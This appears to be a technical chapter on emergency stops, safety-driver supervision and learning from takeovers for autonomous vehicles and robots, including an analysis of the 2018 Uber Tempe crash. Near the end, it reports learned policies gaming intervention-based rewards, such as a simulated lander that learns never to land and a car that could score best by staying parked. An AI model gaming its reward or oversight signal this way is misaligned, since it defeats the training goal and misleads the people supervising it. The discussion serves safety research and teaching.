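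The adjustable valve takes about 50 ms to move, and a failure during that time could leave it at a dangerous intermediate setting. For example, as a car approaches a railway crossing, the planner switches from stopping before the tracks to stopping beyond them, and an intermediate setting could stop the car on the rails. A third valve therefore selects a fixed default, such as full braking, while the adjustable valve moves through a dangerous range.

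Beyerer and colleagues disabled the anti-lock brakes and stability control, then made 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h with three valve settings. On a favourable surface, repeated stops agreed to within 6 m. The team tested the planning unit separately, in simulated traffic, and had not built the lock that would hold the steering wheel in place after a failure. The experiments support the claim that the hydraulic brake works without electricity, but do not show how much safer the complete system would be in traffic.

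For the illustrative vehicle, a simpler brake that always engages fully is probably enough. Beyerer and colleagues themselves expect full braking to be safest at low speed on dry city roads.

### Wireless stops and the heartbeat

A radio emergency stop relies on a heartbeat, a message that the transmitter repeats several times a second, because a radio link has no loop of current to interrupt. If the receiver gets no valid message within a set time, called the timeout, it stops the vehicle.

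An emergency stop has to treat the absence of a message as a stop command. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before the stop command reached it, so its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received. The team then added a watchdog to the motor controller board, which shut the motors down after one second without a signal. A watchdog on the main computer would not have helped if the fault lay between that computer and the motors.

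The heartbeat should also depend on the software it is meant to monitor, because a heartbeat from an unrelated timer could continue after the main program had frozen. In *OpenPodcar* (2022), the motors shut down unless a correctly formatted and timestamped command arrives within 0.1 s, and the main software must check its own status before sending one.

Timeouts vary widely between applications. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical values below 30 ms for factory machines. The HALO race car waits 10 s for its base station's heartbeat, long enough to drive through radio dead zones. At 30 km/h, the illustrative vehicle would travel 0.25 m in 30 ms and 83 m in 10 s. HALO's longer timeout avoids needless stops on a racetrack, but while the link is down, the base station cannot use it to stop the car.

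A very short timeout causes false stops. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 heartbeat messages a second and the link loses 1% of them at random. Stopping after one missed message would halt the vehicle about every five seconds, while stopping after three in a row would halt it about every 14 hours. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when the vehicle is behind a building, so the team should drive the whole route and record the longest gap before choosing a timeout.

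*Athena* (2026) reports a more systematic test of a rescue robot's wireless stop, which cuts power after 300 ms without messages. The researchers toggled the stop 1,000 times in each of five radio conditions, including through a building wall, and found it reliable. They timed how long power took to return, which measures the radio delay well but excludes the 300 ms timeout. At 95% confidence, 1,000 successes in one condition are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

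### A delay budget for the illustrative vehicle

Suppose the vehicle has a wireless stop that sends a heartbeat every 50 ms and times out after 300 ms, or six missed messages. In the worst case, the link fails just after a heartbeat arrives and the operator presses the button at that moment. The relay and brake build-up together make up the 0.2 s machine delay used in earlier examples.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 10 km/h | Distance at 30 km/h |
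|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat timeout | 0.30 s | 0.8 m | 2.5 m |
| Relay opens | 0.05 s | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Brake force builds up | 0.15 s | 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 0.6 s or 1.7 s | 0.8 m | 6.9 m |
| Total | 1.1 s or 2.2 s | 2.2 m | 11.1 m |

If the link is working, a stop message arrives within about 50 ms and the total stopping distances fall to 1.5 m and 9.0 m. With the one-second timeout from the public-space robots, they would rise to 4.1 m and 16.9 m. None of these distances includes how far the vehicle travels while the operator reacts. For an obstacle 15 m ahead at 30 km/h, the 300 ms timeout cuts the time available to react from 0.8 s to under 0.5 s.

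### Common faults and how to find them

A quick test of the button on a stationary vehicle does not reveal most of these faults. Trials should start with the wheels off the ground, then move to walking pace on a clear road.

| Fault | What can happen | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The button only disengages the computer | The vehicle coasts | Press it at low speed with nobody touching the pedals |
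| The stop circuit and the computer share a power supply | One electrical fault disables both | Disconnect that supply while the wheels turn and see whether the brake engages |
| The motor board repeats its last command | The vehicle drives on out of range | Switch off the transmitter while the wheels turn, then repeat at the far end of the route |
| A reset restarts motion | The vehicle moves while someone is inspecting it | Reset the stop while the policy is still commanding speed |
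| One relay contact has welded shut | The backup contact is the only one left | Test each channel separately |
| Nobody has tested the stop under load | The stopping distance is longer than expected | Measure it with full payload, downhill and at top speed |

The load test can give a considerably longer braking distance. A brake that slows the empty 500 kg vehicle at 5 m/s² exerts 2,500 N. With 160 kg of passengers, the same force slows the vehicle at only 3.8 m/s², and the braking distance from 30 km/h grows from 6.9 m to 9.2 m. On a 5% downhill slope, the loaded vehicle needs about 10.5 m. The team should use the longest measured distance when it sets the speed limit for the campus road.

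These measurements remain valid after the policy is retrained if the stop bypasses the learned controller and the vehicle's load and top speed stay the same. If a humanoid relies on a learned balancing policy to halt, its team has to repeat the stopping tests whenever that policy changes.

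## Supervising a learned controller from the driver's seat

The stopping distances measured in those tests start when somebody presses the button. A safety driver has to get to that point first. A takeover has five steps:

1. The hazard comes into view.
2. The driver notices that the controller is not dealing with it.
3. The driver decides to intervene.
4. A hand or foot reaches the controls and makes a deliberate input.
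5. The vehicle responds.

The delay and braking figures used so far cover only the fifth step. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the human part of these transitions. It cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations. Most of the variation in drivers' response times therefore probably comes from noticing and deciding.

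### How long a takeover takes

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the system's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. They calculate a mean of 1.14 s from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. An earlier analysis they cite gives a mean of 2.72 s for 520 cases from the research literature, with individual study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 s.

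Liang and colleagues take the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 s as a sign that real cars and driving simulators can give quite different results. Also, the people in the manufacturers' cars were probably already watching the road, while many experiments give participants another task.

The table shows the effect of these times for the illustrative vehicle, braking at 5 m/s². The 6 s row is an invented example of a slow response.

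| Time before braking starts | Stopping distance at 10 km/h | Stopping distance at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (machine alone) | 1.3 m | 8.6 m |
| 1.14 s | 3.9 m | 16.4 m |
| 2.72 s | 8.3 m | 29.6 m |
| 6 s | 17.4 m | 56.9 m |

The rows for human drivers leave out the time brake force takes to build up, which would add just over a metre at 30 km/h. Even without it, a driver with the faster mean could not stop in time for an obstacle that appears 15 m ahead at that speed.

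The slow row matters because the distributions have a long tail on the slow side, so a speed limit set from the mean will leave a fair number of drivers without enough time. Conditions also affect the times. In one experiment in the review, dense traffic raised young drivers' mean time from 2.58 to 3.52 s, while a phone conversation in light traffic added less than 0.2 s. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have a larger time budget. In another experiment, the mean was 2.07 s with a 3 s budget and 3.47 s with an 11 s budget.

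For systems that do request a takeover, researchers often test a time budget of 7 s, and the recommendations in the review run from 5 to 15 s. Liang and colleagues subtract measured takeover times, which average 2.65 s, from the recommended budgets and find an average buffer of 6.00 s. To allow for both the takeover and the buffer at 30 km/h, the example vehicle would have to request a takeover 72 m before the problem. If the request comes much earlier, the driver may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm.

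### Silent failures

All these measurements start from a takeover request. In a silent failure there is no request, so the driver has to work out from the vehicle's behaviour that something is wrong, and the first sign may be only that the vehicle has not slowed down.

Suppose the illustrative vehicle's policy normally brakes at 2 m/s² for a person standing in the road. From 30 km/h, it starts to slow 17.4 m away. Until then, a working policy and a failed one look identical from the driver's seat. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² must start at least 6.9 m away to stop in time. If the policy has failed, the car covers the distance between those two points in 1.25 s, barely more than the faster mean takeover time and less than half the slower one.

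Driving more slowly does not solve this by itself, because the policy then also brakes later. At 10 km/h the same calculation leaves 0.4 s. It is better to make the policy brake earlier. If it normally slowed at about 1.2 m/s² from 30 m away, the driver would have 2.8 s to notice a failure to brake.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, note that most research concerns requested takeovers, although silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars. They cite one experiment in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left the lane more often. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

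In a simulator study, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures. One group had no aid. The others had a head-up display that showed boxes around detected objects, the vehicle's planned path, or both. A pedestrian without a box, or a planned path that runs through a pedestrian, warns the driver of a failure before the vehicle should have slowed. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. The analysis suggests that takeovers improved because drivers were more aware of the situation.

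This is a promising aid for safety drivers, but the participants experienced six failures in one experiment, so they had good reason to expect another. A safety driver on the campus road might go weeks without one.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point without a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the vehicle's data and cabin video.

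| Time before impact | Speed | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 s before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Lidar classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | "Other", partly in the lane; the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
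| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | "Bicycle", fully in the path; the system suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator's steering disengages the system | Steers left |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The sensors had detected the woman in good time, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. Each time, it treated her as a new object with no past movement and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

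Uber deliberately designed the system to suppress its response to an emergency for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. During that second the car covered nearly 19 m, and the operator was the only safeguard against a danger the software had already detected.

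Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British closed-course test, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy or hit it much more slowly.

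The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 s to notice the woman and begin to respond. The lower figure appears to come from subtracting the car's 2.1 s stopping time from the 3.9 s that remained when it left a curve. This underestimates the time available, because a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The NTSB's distance of 74 m for the same moment gives a limit of about 2.6 s. A driver who responded in 1.14 s would have stopped well short of her, while one who took 2.72 s might still have hit her, though at a much lower speed.

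The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 s without a break. She told investigators that she had been attending to the vehicle's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

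The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the decline in performance when people monitor an automated system inadequately. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, who now also had to log events on the tablet. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

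How much responsibility falls on the operator rather than the company depends partly on whether her behaviour was unusual. The NTSB calls her longest glance deliberate distraction, but it also treats prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Uber's records also suggest that her behaviour was not unusual. In the eleven months to February 2018, its infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but continued to put only one person in each car.

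### Why rarer failures can be harder to catch

The NTSB cites research in which people detected fewer failures when the automation seldom failed. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, turn this into a warning about test programmes. Let f be the number of controller failures per kilometre and m the share that the safety driver fails to handle. Then:

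rate of unhandled failures = f × m

Development reduces f, but it may also increase m, because a driver who has seen nothing go wrong for days pays less attention. Koopman and Osyk divide a controller's development, from crude to mature, into five regions.

| Region | Controller failures | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous ones every few seconds | The driver should end the test and ask for more development |
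| 2 | Moderately frequent | The driver stays alert; the main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue |
| 3 | Infrequent | The driver loses focus and may respond late or wrongly |
| 4 | Very infrequent, and the system detects most of them | Even a fairly disengaged driver can cope if the warning comes early enough |
| 5 | Essentially none | The driver is there in case that expectation is wrong |

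They consider region 3 the most dangerous. An invented example shows how it could be worse than region 2. Suppose a controller in region 2 fails once every 10 km and the driver catches 99.9% of the failures, so one gets past the driver every 10,000 km. After a year of work, the controller is in region 3 and fails only once every 1,000 km, but the driver now catches only 80% of the failures. One gets past the driver every 5,000 km, twice as often as before, even though the controller fails far less often.

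Koopman and Osyk's curves and these percentages are hypothetical. The research supports the direction of the effect but does not establish that m rises fast enough to outweigh the fall in f, which the argument depends on. If the driver in the example still caught 95% of failures after the improvement, the driver would miss one every 20,000 km and the vehicle would be safer than before.

The problem is also limited, because m cannot exceed 1. Once the controller in the example fails less than once every 10,000 km, the public would be no worse off than at the start even if the driver were asleep. The public could be worse off while the failure rate is between one per 10 km and one per 10,000 km, and a development programme could spend years in that range.

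It is difficult to measure directly how reliably a driver catches failures. To show with 95% confidence that a driver catches 99.9% of them, a team would need about 3,000 staged failures without a miss, and a driver who faced that many would be far more alert than one on an ordinary shift. Teams should therefore be wary of relaxing supervision because the controller has improved. Koopman and Osyk recommend tightening supervision during the middle of development, and they want any safety case for road testing to show that a human can supervise the controller given its pattern of failures.

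### Choosing and training safety drivers

The main standard for this work is J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). It covers test drivers inside the vehicle on public roads and excludes closed courses and remote driving. According to SAE International's *J3018 202012* (2020), novices should work alongside experienced testers, and this edition incorporates guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The consortium's guidance (AVSC, 2019) is more detailed and free to read. The consortium has since issued separate advice on training remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

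AVSC recommends at least three years' driving experience, no serious violations in the past three years, a drug test and an interview about attitude. The ideal candidate likes new technology but expects it to fail. The first items are easy to check but would probably have made little difference in the Tempe crash, where the NTSB ruled out the operator's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Attitude is more relevant, but an interview is a weak test of how someone will behave after several uneventful weeks.

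Training then moves from the classroom to a closed course, where trainees first learn how the vehicle normally behaves. Instructors then inject faults, either by creating situations the system cannot handle or by running it in a degraded state. AVSC rules out fault injection on public roads and calls for regular refresher training, since drivers rarely practise these skills in ordinary testing.

The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training in a programme that used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers. Such exercises teach people how to respond to a hazard they have noticed, but do much less to keep them watching the road on the seventy-fourth trip along the same route.

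Fault injection can also measure how long drivers take to intervene when the vehicle has not asked them to. Data on this are mostly missing from the literature. On the private road, an instructor could secretly make the example vehicle's policy ignore a foam figure and record when the driver looks at the figure, moves a foot and presses the brake. Trials spread over ordinary shifts would include slow takeovers.

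In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman considers the standard an excellent starting point but a bit light on measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk. To him, it seems to treat training as sufficient. Even an alert driver can do little if the computer can retain control of the steering. Koopman also wants the takeover controls and the stop button to meet ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, even if the rest of the prototype does not.

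### Keeping the driver attentive

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the system. For total working hours, it borrows from other transport rules, such as the 10-hour driving limit for US bus drivers, and acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers. The borrowed limits come from jobs that keep people mostly active. Uber later chose a stricter limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Neither rule would have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened about 45 minutes into the operator's driving that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

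A second person can help watch the road and take notes for the driver. The NTSB concluded that when Uber removed the second operator, it increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a layer of protection. Uber put two people in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. Pennsylvania's guidance calls for a second person above 25 mph (40 km/h) unless the driver has had enhanced training.

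If a second observer caught half of what the driver in the invented example missed, the distance between unhandled failures would rise from 5,000 to 10,000 km. The real gain could be smaller, because two people on the same dull road may lose concentration at the same time. AVSC recommends two-person crews during early testing. If Koopman and Osyk are right, the second person is at least as valuable later, when failures are rare and managers are most tempted to cut the position to save money.

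Gaze monitoring addresses the Tempe failure most directly. AVSC recommends cameras that check alertness, head position and whether the driver's eyes are on the road, preferably with immediate warnings. If there are no immediate warnings, it recommends that someone review the recordings periodically. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor.

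In the three minutes before the crash, the operator glanced away from the road seven times for at least 3 s. An alarm set at 3 s would have sounded repeatedly before the final glance. During the final glance, it would have sounded about 3 s before impact, leaving her a second or two to find the hazard and brake. The earlier alarms would have been more useful, provided someone was ready to order the car back. Even so, a gaze camera cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

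### Deciding when to take over

Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. That shortens the fourth step of a takeover, which is already the most predictable, but Uber's rule about when to act hindered the earlier steps. The NTSB notes that Uber expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the system had made an error or misclassified something. An operator who followed this rule would have had to wait, even though the suppression of braking had already left little time.

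AVSC's training has the opposite aim, teaching drivers to recognise the system's limits and take control before the situation becomes unsafe. For this to work, drivers need limits they can judge from the seat. On the campus road, the rule might be to brake if the vehicle has not started to slow by the time it is 30 m from a person in its path. But if the policy normally starts braking at 17.4 m, the driver would take over at nearly every pedestrian, so the team would have to change the policy's braking along with the rule.

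Steering also needs a limit. At 30 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the vehicle sideways by about 15 cm a second. A driver who takes 2.72 s to respond lets it drift another 0.4 m, so a rule to act half a metre from the kerb leaves a margin of only about 0.1 m.

Early takeovers will sometimes interrupt a controller that was about to do the right thing. The team loses some test data, and if it trains on takeovers, the interruption also affects what the controller later learns. Sudden braking can also surprise whoever is following. These drawbacks are usually small compared with a missed failure, but a programme's reporting can make them seem larger. California requires developers to report how often their systems disengage, and the NTSB notes the criticism that this could encourage a developer to keep a system engaged closer to the limit of safe operation. A team that treats a low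 takeover count as a sign of progress gives its safety drivers the same reason to delay taking over.

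## Using takeovers and stops to train the controller

Each takeover leaves a record that a team can use to train the controller. For the example vehicle, the log would hold the camera images from the preceding seconds, the policy's proposed steering and speed, and what the safety driver did instead. An emergency stop provides less information. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that a signal of this kind marks a behaviour as unacceptable without specifying a better one.

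### Learning to drive from takeovers alone

The illustrative vehicle's weight, camera, private road and first speed limit come from a real experiment. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, starting from random weights, to make a two-seat Renault Twizy follow a lane. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous car.

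At each step, the policy received a reward equal to the car's forward speed. The episode ended when the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Summing speed over time gives distance, so the total reward was higher the further the car drove before a takeover.

The learning method used two networks, one to choose the steering and target speed and another to estimate the future reward from that choice. Random noise in the commands made the car try different actions. Stronger noise exposed the car to more situations but made it harder for the safety driver to anticipate. After each takeover, the driver needed about 10 s to return the car to the middle of the lane, while the on-board computer spent about 25 s on 250 training steps.

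Kendall and colleagues set the discount γ to 0.9, which limits how much a takeover lowers the scores of earlier actions. If the policy acts ten times a second, the reward lost through a takeover is weighted at 35% for an action taken one second earlier and only 4% for one taken three seconds earlier. A mistake that takes three seconds to become visible therefore barely lowers the score of the action that caused it.

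Some takeovers were not caused by the policy's driving, for example when another driver wanted to use the road. The safety driver could then choose an "undo" task, which discarded the episode and restored the model to its earlier state.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 | 7.35 |
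| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 | 22.7 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | no takeover |

The most successful version used an extra network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. It learned to drive the whole 250 m after covering less than that distance in training. However, the table gives the best result for each version, and the team had already tuned the training settings in simulation. The experiment shows that the method can work on one quiet road, but not how often it would work there.

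Kendall and colleagues also expect the training signal to weaken as takeovers become rarer. If the example vehicle drove at 30 km/h and needed one takeover every 1,000 km, it would drive for about 33 hours between failure signals.

### Copying the driver's corrections

Imitation learning gets more from a takeover because it also uses the driver's correction. Most of its methods build on DAgger, the cycle described earlier in which an expert labels the states the policy reached and the team retrains on all the data. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) also let the expert choose some of the actions during the runs, and they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

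If plain imitation has an error rate ε on the expert's own states, its extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε. With enough rounds and data, the main term for DAgger is uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the learned policies reach and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. For the 900 decisions of a run on the private road, with both error rates at 0.0001 and u at 5, T²ε is 81 and uTε is 0.45. If even an expert could not recover from a mistake, u could be as large as T and DAgger would lose this advantage. Its guarantee is therefore most useful where the expert can still recover, as in the acceptable states.

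Labelling is awkward for a human driver, who has to give steering commands that the car may not follow. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this lack of feedback makes the driver's labels worse, and that a partly trained policy controls the car in the meantime. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that people in an earlier drone project labelled slowed-down video after each flight. This improved the labels but left nobody in direct control during the flight.

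*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) presents SafeDAgger, which automates the handover. A second network predicts whether the policy's steering will differ from a trusted driver's by more than a threshold. If so, the trusted driver takes over, and only those states are added to the new training data. In a racing simulator, the policy drove without failures after three rounds, and the trusted driver's share of the driving fell over those rounds.

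The trusted driver was a program with perfect information about the simulated road, and it could take over instantly. Zhang and Cho also tried predicting the deviation one second ahead, but one second is shorter than the faster average takeover time of 1.14 s. Their threshold ignored braking, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake for a stationary car would have passed the check.

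In human-gated DAgger, a human expert decides when to take over. Kelly and colleagues trained an initial policy on 10,000 recorded actions. The policy then drove until the expert judged the situation unsafe, took control and brought the car back to a safe position. They added only the expert's actions during these recoveries to the training data, and repeated the process for five rounds of up to 2,000 actions each.

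Kelly and colleagues tested the trained controllers on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. In about a kilometre of driving per method, the controller trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times. The one trained with ordinary DAgger collided once and left the road once, and the one trained with the human-gated version did neither. Kelly and colleagues consider this too little driving for firm conclusions. They also warn against using the human-gated version where the expert cannot recognise and respond to danger quickly.

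Takeovers can help set up a runtime monitor as well as train the policy. The policy consisted of several networks, and the team measured its doubt by how much their outputs disagreed. They set a threshold by averaging the doubt at the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started in states with doubt below this threshold than in states above it.

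Interventions can also reduce how much data a team needs from human operators. Goecks and colleagues had people demonstrate landings of a simulated drone, then correct the trained policy as it flew the drone. Combining demonstrations with corrections worked better than demonstrations alone and used 32% less data on average.

### Scoring the driver's action against the policy's

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents H-DSAC, a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning. When the driver overrides the policy, training moves the estimated value of the driver's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. The method uses no other reward.

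Most driving involves no takeover, so the method spreads these values back to earlier actions. It moves the value of each action towards the discounted value of the next one, with an extra term that encourages varied behaviour. Ignoring that term, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of an action one step before an overridden one would tend towards −0.9, and the value of an action ten steps before would tend towards −0.35. The policy can then learn to avoid situations that usually lead to a takeover.

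In the simulator tests, H-DSAC reached the destination in 83% of episodes, compared with 80% for the closest rival, 30% for human-gated DAgger and 97% for the human demonstrator. Its lead over the closest rival is within the spread between runs. The gain in safety during training is clearer. H-DSAC had a safety cost, essentially a count of collisions, of 32 over 50,000 steps. The same kind of reinforcement learning without human help had a safety cost of about 7,400 over a million steps, nearly 12 times as high per step.

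Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University. The policy received distances to obstacles, the vehicle's position in the lane and upcoming route points instead of raw images. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten per second, which is 2.8 hours, although the paper gives about two.

The vehicle behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, but had fallen by step 60,000. From about 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the training route without help.

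It also drove a second route that it had not trained on, passing an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and crossing a busy junction. That is better evidence of generalisation than another lap of the first route. However, Li and colleagues do not give the number of attempts or takeovers for these drives, and both routes were on the same campus.

### Corrections in robot manipulation

Recent work on robot arms and hands often starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models plan a short sequence of actions at a time. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), a person can overwrite any part of the sequence while the rest stays as planned. The researchers start this stage only once the robot succeeds in roughly 40% of attempts, and if necessary they first use human demonstrations to reach that rate.

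Copying every correction exactly can be a mistake. *BEE* (2026) reports that human corrections are consistent along some directions of movement and variable along others. Its system therefore learns how a person would probably correct each action and how consistent that correction is in each direction. It averaged 91.2% success over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of online data. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

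Humanoids are harder to correct well, because a person has to control the whole body and the fingers remotely. *ROVE* (2026) describes these corrections as often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and uses a learned value estimate to extract a better policy from them. Vehicle teams have a similar problem when a startled safety driver brakes too hard or swerves, since the driver's exact movements may not be worth copying even though the intervention may have been necessary.

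### Learning when to end an episode

A team can also train an automatic trigger for ending an episode, so that the policy wastes less time exploring useless states. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, call this a learned emergency stop. It is part of the training software and does not replace the independent stop button. The method has four steps:

1. Record a number of runs by a demonstrator. The states are enough, so a video without steering data may do.
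2. For each state s, estimate h(s), the probability that a run visits s at least once.
3. Remove the least visited states, provided that their values of h(s) add up to no more than an allowance ξ.
4. Train with any reinforcement learning method, ending the episode with no further reward if the policy enters a removed state.

Let J be the expected total reward in an episode of H steps, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. If the team knows h(s) exactly, then:

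J(demonstrator) − J(best policy with the stops) ≤ H × Σh(s) ≤ ξH

The sum is over the removed states. The demonstrator's behaviour loses reward only in runs that enter one of them. Such a run occurs with probability at most Σh(s) and loses at most H.

Suppose the team divides the private road into zones and removes three, which demonstrators enter in 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1% of runs. A run has 900 steps, so the loss is at most 900 × 0.007, or 6.3 steps' worth of reward. If the reward measures progress, that is less than 2 m of the 250 m road.

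The bound limits the loss of average reward but doesn't limit danger. If the demonstrators entered the 0.4% zone only to swerve around a child, removing it would hardly change the average reward but would discourage a manoeuvre that could save a life. A team should check why demonstrators visited a rare state before removing it.

In practice the team has to estimate h(s), which makes the guarantee very weak. For 100 zones, an extra error of 0.01 in the allowance and 95% confidence, the formula of Ainsworth and colleagues requires about 380 million demonstrations. But in their experiment on a small simulated grid, ten demonstrations were enough, and removing half the states made learning much faster with little loss. In a simulated running task, the stops kept the policy from settling for scooting along on its back. No comparable test on a real vehicle supports using so few demonstrations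 there.

### Late takeovers and hidden outcomes

When a safety driver takes over, the team can't see what the policy would have done. If the driver brakes 30 m from a pedestrian, the policy might have braked safely at 17.4 m, or not at all. Training that treats every takeover as an error will penalise the policy equally in both cases. To find out which would have happened, the team can replay the scene in simulation, or repeat it on the track with a foam figure and let the policy continue.

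Waiting longer to take over, however, can leave the controller's original mistake uncorrected. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off its path until an expert steers it away from a tree. From that data, the robot would learn to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Their human experts sometimes reacted late or waited to see whether the policy would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a simulated crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect experts to intervene later as the policy improves and they trust it more, which would make the corrections less useful as training progresses.

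Their remedy is to ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each intervention was. A learned cost function then spreads the penalty over a longer period before the takeover. In simulation, this worked better than methods that ignored the delay.

The action a person overrides may not be the mistake. In real intervention data, *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that the policy's latest action was about as good, relative to the best available one, whether or not a person intervened. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed. This is a problem for H-DSAC, which gives −1 to the overridden action and relies on that value spreading backward to reach the earlier cause.

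Long takeovers can also dilute the training data. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) cites the argument that a person who keeps control for too long adds examples of things the policy can already do. A safety driver who corrects a drift and then drives the remaining 200 m supplies a few seconds of useful correction and more than a minute of ordinary lane following.

### Excessive caution and reliance on rescue

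A cautious safety driver might brake whenever someone stands near the kerb. A policy trained on those takeovers may learn to stop for every bystander, which creates the risks of unnecessary stops described earlier. It may also learn to avoid the places where takeovers happen. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that a policy rewarded for distance driven might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

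Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated lander. The supervisor stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid these stops learned never to land. A road vehicle with a reward of −1 per takeover and 0 otherwise could get the highest score by staying parked. The Twizy's reward prevented this solution because a stationary car earned nothing.

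The researchers address this by penalising interventions while keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already encodes some knowledge of the task. In their tests, this improved performance even when interventions carried little information. The method depends on the earlier policy, which for a vehicle might come from ordinary demonstrations.

A policy may also come to depend on takeovers. Zhang and Cho's initial policy completed its test laps when the trusted driver could take over, but drove poorly alone. The trusted driver was in control 7% of the time without traffic and 11% of the time with it. Results that include takeovers therefore measure the combined performance of the policy and its supervisor.

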